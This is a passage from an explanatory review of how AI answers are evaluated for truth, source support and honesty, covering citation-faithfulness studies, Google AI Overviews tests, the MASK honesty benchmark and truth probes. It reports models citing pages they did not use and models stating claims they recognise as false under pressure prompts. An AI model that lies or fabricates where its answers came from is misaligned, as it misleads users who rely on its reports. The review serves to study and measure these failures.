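Seo and colleagues could also read only 58.3% of the 396,670 linked pages, so the true share of unsuitable sources could be higher or lower than the share they measured. They call their failure rates lower bounds because forums and blogs, which are often unsuitable sources, blocked their program most often. But about a quarter of the unreadable pages were PDFs and similar files, many of them from official bodies and research journals, and the researchers acknowledge that losing these raises the measured share. Losing PDFs also affects models unequally, since they made up 17% of GPT-5's citations and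 3% of Haiku's.

### Agreement with trusted publishers

A tester can measure how often a model agrees with particular publishers, instead of scoring types of page. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) defines "trusted source alignment" as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or disputed matters. The Google team collected 20,871 claims that fact-checking journalists had reviewed. The main test uses the 14,225 with a clear verdict of true or false. Each prompt gives the date and country of the review and asks for a one-word answer to a question such as whether scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid.

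The journalists judged most of these claims false, so a model that always answered "No" would agree with 88% of the verdicts. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which gives such a model 50%. The smallest of three versions of Google's PaLM-2 scored 51%, the middle one 72% and the largest 80%. Adding search results to the prompt raised the middle version's score by only two points.

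The wording of the request had a much larger effect on some answers. When the prompt stated a claim and asked for a short article about it, the middle version went along with 90% of the false claims. A model can therefore agree with fact-checkers when asked a neutral question but contradict them when asked to help spread the claim.

The harder problem is who chooses the publishers. Bashlovkina and colleagues accepted fact-checkers that had signed the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses them every year for qualities such as non-partisanship and openness about funding. They list this dependence on one organisation as a limitation and would prefer a consensus of publishers, but someone would still have to decide which publishers count towards it. Evans and colleagues had a similar worry about any body that judges truth.

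Fact-checkers make mistakes, as Bashlovkina and colleagues point out, so the score has the same weakness as any test with errors in its answer key. The score also doesn't involve citations, and a model can agree with a fact-checker without having seen the article.

### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set out what it takes for a citation to show an answer's origin. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

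- the cited document was among those the model retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

In work on summaries, "faithful" requires only support, so a citation can be faithful in that sense and still misrepresent the answer's origin.

Some systems are designed to write an answer and then search for pages to cite. Others retrieve pages first, write an answer without links, and then run a separate search for the links. In either case, the links don't show which pages, if any, shaped the answer. A system that writes the answer and its links together from the retrieved pages may be citing the pages it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

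The natural way to test whether an answer came from the cited page is to change the page and ask again. An experimenter could change the bridge's date on the page from 1932 to 1934. If the answer changes to 1934, the model is using the page. If it stays at 1932, the model may be relying on its training or on another retrieved page with the same date. Removing the page is a similar test. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original citation was misleading, because the model may have used the page the first time and something else the second. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by requiring that, after the change, the model either give a different statement or reach the same one in a different way.

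Their own experiment tests something else, that adding irrelevant material should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents, and gave it real users' questions with five passages from Wikipedia. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. In the runs where the phrase reappeared in the answer (63% to 70% of them), the model cited the altered document for it at these rates:

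| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A phrase of two to four tokens (words or parts of words) at the end of a page is hardly evidence for anything, so the model seems to have chosen many citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign of "post-rationalization", in which a model answers from memory and then looks for documents that agree. But the experiment doesn't show that the model answered from memory, because the page it originally cited could still be in its input, and it may have read the answer there before citing the altered page.

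The abstract's figure of 57% for citations that may lack faithfulness comes from documents altered to attract a bad citation, so it is not an estimate for the model's ordinary citations. Wallat and colleagues also tested only one model, and they acknowledge that the added text could have changed how the model arrived at its answer.

Two later examples from CITETRACE are some evidence that current models do the same. Asked about the differences between two image-recognition systems, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly described one system's network layers but cited a tutorial that contains none of those details. It presumably got them from training or from another page. On a question about the amount of vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but every citation from the two Claude models passed the support check, while 80% or more of those from the Google and Perplexity models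 failed. A model that gives the standard answer but cites pages that don't contain it probably got the answer elsewhere.

Where an answer came from matters more to readers who rely on the system to have weighed the evidence than to those who open the page and judge it for themselves. Suppose a search returns four pages that date the bridge to 1932 and one that dates it to 1923, and the model already leans towards 1923 from its training. If it looks only for a page that agrees with it, it will cite the fifth, and the reader will never learn about the other four. Wallat and colleagues are particularly concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and simply checking that the source supports the answer may not be enough.

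### Tracing answers to training text

If an answer came from the model's training, its source is somewhere in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that traces outputs back to trillions of training tokens. The system looks for the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text, retrieves documents that contain them and ranks those documents with BM25, a standard formula for comparing words. This requires access to the training text.

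The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching four trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

A match shows that the words were in the training text. Influence is a claim about what the model would have done without them. For a training set D, a document d in it and an answer r, one could define it as

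influence = log p_D(r) − log p_D∖d(r)

where p_D(r) is the probability of r under a model trained on all of D, and p_D∖d(r) is its probability under a model trained in the same way without d. To measure this directly, a developer would have to train the model again for every document in question. A text search measures neither probability.

Suppose a thousand training documents contain the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." Removing any one of them, including the top search result, would barely change the model's answer, although together they may be the whole reason for it. Some matches are also coincidences, because a model can produce a common phrase like "opened to traffic in" from general patterns of English, whether or not any particular document contained it.

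Matches are more informative for arbitrary facts that appear only once. If a model gives the correct birthday of an obscure person and only one training document contains it, the model very probably learned it from that document, since a guess would almost certainly be wrong. But a search for exact words can miss another document that gives the date in a different form.

A document can also influence an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on code snippets in which variables and other items had been renamed. The test used mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the true source comes first in the results, ½ when it comes second, and so on. OLMoTrace beat a rival method called HST on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points lower on snippets longer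 than 15 tokens. Longer snippets contain more of the changed names, and each one interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. Paraphrase would cause the same difficulty in ordinary prose. If a model learned the bridge's date from "The Prime Minister's rival cut the ribbon in 1932" and answered "It opened in 1932", the answer would share little more than the year with its source.

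## How true statements and supported statements come apart

A statement can be true or false, and its cited source may or may not support it, which gives four cases. In the table below, a chatbot says when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (the correct year is 1932). The last column gives a similar case from a commercial system.

| Case | Chatbot's answer and cited page | Case from a commercial system |
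|---|---|---|
| True and supported | "1932", with a page that gives 1932 | Claude Haiku 4.5 explained why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, almost in the words of the blog it cited |
| True but unsupported | "1932", with a page that gives no date | Grok 4.1 Fast correctly described the layers of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial without those details |
| False but supported | "1923", with a page that wrongly gives 1923 | Google reported that a journalist had won a hot-dog-eating contest, which he had invented in a blog post |
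| False and unsupported | "1923", with a page that gives 1932 | Google found no record that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the hall's list, which includes him |

The Claude and Grok cases come from CITETRACE, the collection of citations that Seo and colleagues analysed. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, but Haiku's advice agrees with what blood services tell donors. The Google cases come from The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), which first appeared in The New York Times. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results.

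The journalist, Thomas Germain, had heard a marketing executive argue that people could become recognised experts by saying so in a blog post. He published a post about a South Dakota championship that never took place and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's summary put him at the top of a list of hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his made-up win. A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples are searches people wouldn't make. That's a fair response to this example, but a search about a small company may also find only one page, probably written by the company.

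In the Yo-Yo Ma case, Google had the right page but misread it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar mistake. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

Some false answers are hard to classify as supported or unsupported. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it opened in May 1986. One of Google's three links led to a Facebook page with no date, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A tester who looks for any supporting sentence would count the answer as supported, but one who reads the whole Wikipedia page probably would not.

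### Two averages and their overlap

Testers often report truth and support as separate averages. Suppose that 90% of a system's claims are true and 85% are supported. These figures don't determine how many claims are both, only a range:

max(0, P(T) + P(S) − 1) ≤ P(T and S) ≤ min(P(T), P(S))

Out of 100 claims, 10 are false and 15 are not supported by their sources. The number of claims that are both true and supported can range from 75, if no claim has both faults, to 85, if all the false claims are also unsupported.

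| Per 100 claims | True and supported | True only | Supported only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 75 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Truth and support unrelated | 76.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest overlap | 85 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The overlap between false and unsupported claims matters to a reader who checks every link and rejects unsupported claims. With the smallest overlap, this reader rejects 15 true claims and keeps all 10 false ones, so checking makes things worse. With the largest overlap, the reader rejects all 10 false claims and only 5 true ones. The averages for truth and support are the same in both cases, so a tester has to judge both on the same claims to find out whether checking links helps.

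At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested whether Google's AI Overviews were correct and whether their links supported the correct answers. It used 4,326 questions from the SimpleQA test in October 2025, when the summaries used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The Star reports the share of answers that were correct and the share of correct answers whose links did not completely support them. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

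| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and supported, as a share of all answers | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but unsupported, as a share of all answers | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Google's answers became more accurate between October and February, but a smaller share were both correct and supported by their links. The published figures don't include support for wrong answers, but the share of all answers that were supported must have fallen too. Even if the links supported none of the wrong answers in October and all of them in February, that share would have dropped from 54% to 49%.

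Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that the questions are deliberately tricky and that Oumi verified the answers with its own AI model, which can also make mistakes. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they don't easily explain why accuracy and support moved in opposite directions, because Oumi used the same test both times. The newer model may have known more answers without reading a page, or it may have written longer answers with more details that needed support. Nobody outside Google seems to have tested either explanation.

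### When more support means less truth

The truth rate of a whole answer depends on how often supported claims are true and how often unsupported ones are:

P(T) = P(S) · P(T|S) + (1 − P(S)) · P(T|not S)

P(T|S) is the share of supported claims that are true, and P(T|not S) is the same share among unsupported claims. Suppose that 80% of supported claims are true, but 95% of unsupported ones. This could happen if a system adds no links to simple facts that it knows well, such as the capital of France, but relies on whatever pages it can find for difficult questions. If 60% of its claims are supported, its truth rate is

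0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 86%

If the developer raises support to 95%, the truth rate becomes

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 80.75%, or about 81%

Each percentage-point increase in the share of statements that are supported lowers the share that are true by 0.15 percentage points, the difference between the truth rates of supported and unsupported statements. So a developer who rewards a system for citing sources could make it less truthful without seeing its citation scores fall.

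The calculation assumes that the share of true claims stays fixed among both supported and unsupported claims as support rises. That is reasonable if the system now repeats what its pages contain on subjects where it used to answer from memory. But the developer might leave the claims unchanged and find pages that support more of them. The truth rate would then stay at 86%, and the share of supported claims that are true would rise from 80% to about 85.5%, because 95% of the newly supported claims were already true.

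When supported claims are true more often than unsupported ones, raising the share of supported claims also raises the share of true ones. If 95% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported claims are true, raising support from 60% to 95% raises the truth rate from 89% to about 94%. This is probably more common for obscure facts, where a system without a good page can only guess. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time by itself, and the company says that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. But that compares answers with and without search, and an answer produced with search can still be unsupported.

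Oumi's February figures for AI Overviews don't show whether answers supported by their links were more likely to be correct than unsupported ones, because the figures don't include the share of wrong answers that the links supported. If the links supported all the wrong answers, 82% of supported answers and 100% of unsupported answers were correct. If the links supported none of the wrong answers, 100% of supported answers and 85% of unsupported answers were correct. The two groups would be equally reliable if the links supported 44% of the wrong answers, the same share as for correct answers.

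### When truth and support coincide

Some theoretical work treats support as a guarantee of truth, which is valid only if the sources contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues assumed error-free training data, which makes every false statement ungrounded as well. They could apply their lower bound on false output to ungrounded output only because of this assumption.

Even then, the shares of false and ungrounded output can differ, because some ungrounded guesses are true. A model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 attempts. The share of false output is still a lower bound on the share of ungrounded output.

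Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, offer a formal proof that faithful replies are factual. K stands for the documents a model receives, K_w for world knowledge, and y for the reply:

- y is faithful if some non-empty part of K entails it.
- y is factual if some non-empty part of K_w entails it.

The proof assumes that K is a part of K_w. Any part of K that entails the reply is then also a part of K_w, so the reply is factual. If world knowledge includes only truths, the proof also assumes that the documents contain no errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to a page that gives the wrong year.

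Yang and colleagues also argue that a factual reply need not be faithful. Their proof is incomplete because a reply that follows from a fact outside the documents might also follow from one inside them. The conclusion is still right whenever some fact can't be inferred from the documents.

Their experiments suggest that the two can be only loosely connected in practice. They gave passages from Wikipedia to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model to use in conversation. In one test, they switched from greedy decoding to beam search, a method of choosing words that compares several possible continuations. This raised the faithfulness score from 31.5 to 42.8, but the factuality score only from 87.0 to 87.5.

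Support guarantees truth only if the sources contain no errors and "support" means strict entailment. If "support" means only that a reader would naturally infer the claim, even an accurate source can support a false one. On the morning of 19 March 1932, a newspaper could truthfully have reported that Jack Lang, the state premier, was to cut the ribbon on the Sydney Harbour Bridge that day. Readers would naturally have inferred that he would be the first to cut it, but a man on horseback slashed it with a sword before Lang could.

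A system's true statements are guaranteed to be supported only if its sources contain or imply every truth it might state and it cites the right passage for each one. Unlike a chatbot that answers from the web, one that answers questions about the rules of chess from the official rulebook comes close to meeting both conditions, because the rulebook defines the rules.

### Better citations without better answers

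A developer can also change citation quality with little effect on correctness. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much text a model had to cite at a time. They divided each source document into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four open models 585 questions about the documents. The model always had the whole document and wrote its answer and citations together.

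A single sentence is often not enough to support a claim, even though citing one sounds more precise. In one example, one sentence names a man called Alberic III, and another gives the relationship that the claim depends on. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name, so the citation did not support the answer. A block containing both sentences would have supported it.

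An automated judge scored the citations with F1, which here combines precision (the share of cited blocks that are relevant) and recall (whether the blocks together support the claim). It also compared the answers with reference answers. The table compares single-sentence blocks with the block size that gave each model the best citations.

| Model | Best block size | Change in citation F1 | Correctness with single sentences | Correctness with best block size |
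|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 8 sentences | +28% | 0.631 | 0.617 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 sentences | +59% | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Llama-70B | 32 sentences | +26% | 0.719 | 0.724 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 sentences | +18% | 0.590 | 0.616 |

Citation scores rose by between 18% and 59%, while correctness changed by less than three points in either direction. Only one of the four models, GPT-OSS-120B, gave its best citations and its most correct answers at the same block size.

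Part of the improvement in citations may come from the way they were scored. A block counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant, so a block of 32 sentences is more likely to count than a single sentence. For GPT-OSS-120B's claims with 16 to 31 cited sentences, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with 16-sentence blocks. Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias, and that it usually fell at the largest block size. That shows bigger blocks aren't always better, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in F1 comes from better citations.

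Correctness stayed about the same, which is not very surprising because the models could read the same document every time. It did sometimes rise when the researchers compared only claims that cited similar amounts of text. For Llama-70B's claims with 8 to 15 cited sentences, it rose from 0.677 to 0.739. But the researchers grouped the claims after the models had written them, so the groups may contain different questions. The experiment shows that a citation score can change a great deal while the answers stay about equally correct, but not how truth and support are related when a system has to find its own sources.

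### Wrong papers in biomedical answers

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked the citations that three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, gave when trying to answer unsolved biomedical research questions. The models used ten tools for searching papers, clinical trials and other databases. Only about 0.7% of their 4,863 citations were fabricated, but of the 4,649 real citations that the main automated judge assessed, 15.9% pointed to a paper or trial that did not support the claim.

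In one case, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 remained at about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, so the only error was the identifier in the citation. A reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed it.

The 15.9% rate depends on the judge. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put it at 10.6%, and people without medical training who checked a sample also flagged fewer citations than the main judge. The main judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the tested models, but it gave its own citations the worst ratings, so its scores don't seem biased in its favour. Requiring full support would make the results look much worse, because the main judge found full support in only 37.4% of the citations and partial support in another 46.7%.

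Jeong also tested whether citing the wrong paper was associated with poorly grounded answers. Each question had a checklist that required real evidence for certain claims. Across 879 answers, there was no detectable association between citing a wrong paper and meeting this requirement (risk ratio 1.07, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). A moderate association could still exist, and Jeong says only that independence is "not refuted".

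Of the answers that met the requirement despite a wrong citation, 73% also had a citation that did support its claim. This makes the result less surprising, because an answer can have enough evidence overall and still cite the wrong paper for one of its statements.

The comparison is between support for individual links and support for the answer as a whole. It doesn't measure how truth and support are related, because nobody has a list of correct answers to these unsolved questions. The vaccine example shows that a true claim can have the wrong source, but not how often that happens.

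### Models that repeat false sources

The opposite failure, a false claim with good support, happens when a model faithfully repeats a mistake in its source. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested whether models reproduce their input less faithfully when it is wrong. They turned answers to questions about local Czech and Slovak knowledge into short records, such as a battle and its date. They made false versions by swapping in other names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional versions by using invented ones.

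Nine open models turned each record into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian (a small Slavic language spoken in Germany). An automated judge, Kimi K3, scored how faithful the sentences were to the record, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true records, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for false ones.

Even this small gap may come from the judge. In a sample that people also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points for true records but by only 0.16 for false ones. The difference between those two figures is larger than the gap. With a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the gap was 0.177, but that judge's scores agreed less well with the annotators'.

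A model can object to a false record only if it identifies the record as false, and these models often didn't. When asked to sort the records into true, false and fictional, they were right between 33% and 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. But misclassification doesn't explain everything, because the large models scored almost the same on records they had classed as true (4.94) and records they had classed as false (4.92). They apparently repeated statements even when they had identified them as false.

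In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout was told to use only a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but it wrote 1620, the correct year. The output was true but unfaithful to the record.

If a system repeats whatever it reads, its supported claims will be true about as often as the statements in its sources. In the earlier calculation, where 80% of supported claims were true, about one in five relevant statements in the sources would then be false. The experiment probably exaggerates how passive a search system is, because the models had a single record and clear instructions to follow it. A system that reads several pages may find that they disagree and favor the one that fits what it learned in training. The hot-dog post may have succeeded partly because no other page contradicted it.

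### Counting both faults as hallucination

A tester can combine truth and support in one score instead of reporting them separately. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI legal research tools. Some providers had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The researchers judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited sources supported its main claims. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it.

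| | Source supports the claims | Source does not support the claims | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

By this definition, the answer "1932" is a hallucination if it cites a page that gives no date, but merely incomplete if it cites nothing. Treating a bad citation as worse than none makes sense for lawyers, because a lawyer who cites a case is claiming that it supports the argument. A judge who looks up the case and finds that it doesn't will not excuse the error just because the point of law was correct.

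The definition also covers false answers that a source supports, which are a particular danger in law because sources go out of date. For example, a 1992 US Supreme Court judgment supports a statement about the constitutional test for abortion restrictions that stopped being true when the court overruled the judgment in 2022. If a system cited the old judgment, a test of support alone would pass that statement.

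The combined score can't show which fault a tool has. If a system cites something for every claim and never declines to answer, its hallucination rate is the share of its claims that are false, unsupported or both. With 90% of claims true and 85% supported, that rate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, depending on how many claims are both false and unsupported. Two tools with a rate of 20% might need different repairs if one misstates the law and the other states it correctly but cites the wrong cases.

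On more than 200 legal questions, the three specialised tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The definition of hallucination is still useful, but the figures are for 2024 products and are a weak guide to the tools lawyers use now.

### Whether better sources would close the gap

Giving a system only excellent sources would close part of the gap between truth and support, but not all of it. If the sources contained no errors, every strictly supported claim would be true, so the cases of the hot-dog champion and the 1923 answer with the faulty page would not occur.

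How much perfect sources would help depends on the overlap between true claims and supported claims. In the example where 90% of claims are true and 85% are supported, the smallest possible overlap leaves 10 claims in every hundred supported but false. Perfect sources would make those claims true and raise the truth rate to 100%, but support would stay at 85%. With the largest possible overlap, every supported claim is already true, so perfect sources would change neither figure. The false claims in that case come from misreading, guessing or faulty memory.

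The evidence suggests that systems often fail to support their claims even when they have good sources. GPT-5 had the most suitable sources in CITETRACE but also one of the highest rates of support failure. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims in Google's summaries and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. It also found that source quality and claim fidelity were "largely independent". In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every model had the right document from the start, but many of its citations still didn't support its claims.

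The 11.0% figure may be compatible with Oumi's finding that 56% of correct answers lacked full support, because *Measuring Google AI Overviews* counts single claims while Oumi counted whole answers. An answer lacks full support if even one detail is unsupported. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would have a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89⁷). The close match is partly luck, since real answers vary in length, their errors probably cluster, and the two tests used different questions.

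It seems plausible that clear, well-organised pages are easier to read correctly when the subject is difficult. But a better source wouldn't have helped with Yo-Yo Ma, because Google's answer linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own list, and there can hardly be a better source on who belongs to the hall.

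## Whether a model says what it believes

Honesty, unlike truth and source support, depends on what the speaker believes, so to measure it a tester has to find out something about the model itself. For example, Google's false answer about Yo-Yo Ma was probably not dishonest, because the model seems to have misread the list.

The table shows how honesty and truth can combine when someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (in 1932).

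| Model's belief | Model's answer | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | Yes | Yes |
| 1923 | 1923 | Yes | No |
| 1932 | 1923 | No | No |
| 1923 | 1932 | No | Yes |

The last row could happen if a company told its chatbot to give wrong dates in a trick quiz. The model believes the answer is 1923, so it gives another year, which happens to be correct.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses two football referees, who both say what they believe, to show that honest speakers can be wrong for different reasons. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes. Nobody in his position could have done better without better information. The other has perfect linesmen but thinks that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. To avoid this mistake, he would need a better understanding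 of the world.

Sources use different terms for asserting only what one believes to be true. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, calls it "truthfulness", Evans and colleagues call it "honesty", and Bernard Williams called it "sincerity".

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

The best-known test is MASK, short for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge", which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each one is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The procedure for a yes-or-no proposition is as follows:

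1. The testers give the model a "pressure prompt", which makes a false statement useful. It might ask for a press statement from an organisation that would benefit from a lower poverty rate.
2. They separately ask a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the answers differ, they record that the model has no belief.
3. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions. If those answers don't fit, they again record no belief.
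4. A language model acting as judge reduces every reply to a position on the proposition, or to no clear position.
5. A program compares the position under pressure with the belief. If they match, the reply is honest, and if they conflict, it is a lie. A reply with no clear position is an evasion.
6. The program compares the belief with the known answer to score accuracy.

Accuracy therefore depends only on the neutral answers. A model that knows the poverty rate but denies it in the press statement is accurate but dishonest on that question. If a model wrongly believes the rate was 3% and writes that, it is honest but inaccurate.

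Ren and colleagues left out prompts that make silly requests, concern matters of opinion, or present "new evidence", which might change the model's belief. They count only explicit falsehoods, so a model can mislead by leaving things out and still pass. The automated verdicts agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time on 150 examples they labelled by hand.

MASK also reports that when GPT-4o was asked about its replies after the pressure was removed, its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. The paper treats this as an admission of lying. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that rereads a false statement may only then recognise that it is false.

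### The original finding on scale

In early 2025 Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because people wrote the prompts to make models lie.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring method may explain part of the drop in honesty. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and a model with no stable belief can't be counted as lying. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the checks for stable beliefs more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies.

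Suppose a small model has stable beliefs about 50% of the propositions and contradicts 60% of those beliefs. It then lies in 30% of all cases and scores 70. A large model has stable beliefs about 90% of the propositions and contradicts 50% of those beliefs, so it lies in 45% of all cases and scores 55. The large model gets the worse score even though it contradicts a smaller share of its beliefs.

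A reader commenting on a LessWrong post about *The MASK Benchmark* proposed a score based only on honest and lying replies. The benchmark's team answered that an appendix to the paper already excludes cases where the model has no belief. In its Alignment Forum announcement, the team wrote that the correlation between scale and honesty weakens under such variations but stays negative. The team was confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but was not confident that it gets worse.

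### Results since then

Some developers' models have since scored much higher on honesty. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard of September 2025, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 with extended reasoning, compared with 82.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scored 55.9 and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6. These large differences between capable models suggest that honesty under pressure depends heavily on how developers train them.

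A later version, Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, has a top score of 96.3. Evasions and missing beliefs, which count in a model's favour, make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If this holds for the leading model, it stated its belief in only 61% to 71% of responses. A model that evaded every question would score 100, like the model that answers "No comment" throughout TruthfulQA.

The most recent Claude result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The model had a lower honesty rate on MASK than any Claude model since Mythos Preview. It more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) pushed it to. In its written reasoning it recognised the claims as false, but it went along partly because it judged them "low-harm".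 On factual questions without pressure, it had a higher net score than every other Claude model except Mythos 5. Knowledge and honesty can therefore still move in different directions, though this evidence comes from one model on one test.

Whether those replies are lies is debatable. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. They try to write prompts in which the reply could plausibly deceive somebody, but they don't check the intention in each case. A mock conspiracy article deceives nobody if the user asked for it and knows what it is, but the same article may well deceive a reader who wanted facts and received it because of a website's hidden instructions.

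xAI has changed its scoring to deal with this problem. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as knowingly making false statements that the model intends people to believe, and measures it with MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, gives a rate of 71.9% for an earlier coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, when the company's own limit was 50%. The correction is reasonable in principle, but because both the models and the scoring changed, the figures don't show how much more honest Grok has become.

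### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers have also looked for signs of belief that don't depend on what a model says. As a model reads a sentence, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = h · θ + β

The weights θ and the constant β come from training on statements that people have labelled true or false. Suppose h has two numbers instead of thousands, θ is (2, −1) and β is −1. If "Riga is in Latvia" produces h = (3, 1), its score is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the probe classifies it as true. If "Riga is in Ecuador" produces h = (1, 2), its score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the probe classifies it as false.

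A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible representations. Calling it a "truth direction" means claiming that true statements lie further along it than false ones on any subject, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about medicines. If this were true, a tester could detect lies by comparing a model's statements with the probe's output, without asking the model anything.

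Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most probes force every statement to be either true or false. They define three cases. Here φ is a statement, K is what the model learned in training, and ζ and ξ are chosen thresholds:

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

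"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" belongs to the third case, because both names are invented. A model has no grounds for accepting or rejecting it, but a two-way probe has to label it true or false.

Many probes also read only the last token, often the full stop. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead built a probe that reads every token and learns which ones matter. For example, "The city of Riga is in" can't be true or false until the next word arrives. Three separate classifiers score the statement for "true", "false" and "neither", and a further step combines the scores into probabilities. For doubtful statements, the method can return a set of labels, such as "true or neither".

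In one study, researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including negated statements. Common probes did not find a reliable direction that transferred between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model. The signals for truth and falsehood were not opposites, and statements that were neither true nor false had a signal of their own. This is evidence against a single truth direction, at least as the usual methods find it. The "neither" signal is harder to interpret because the examples use made-up words such as "Kharter", so the probe could be detecting unfamiliar names instead of a lack of knowledge about familiar ones.

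### What a probe cannot show

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without tracking truth. It might track common opinion, or words that often appear together:

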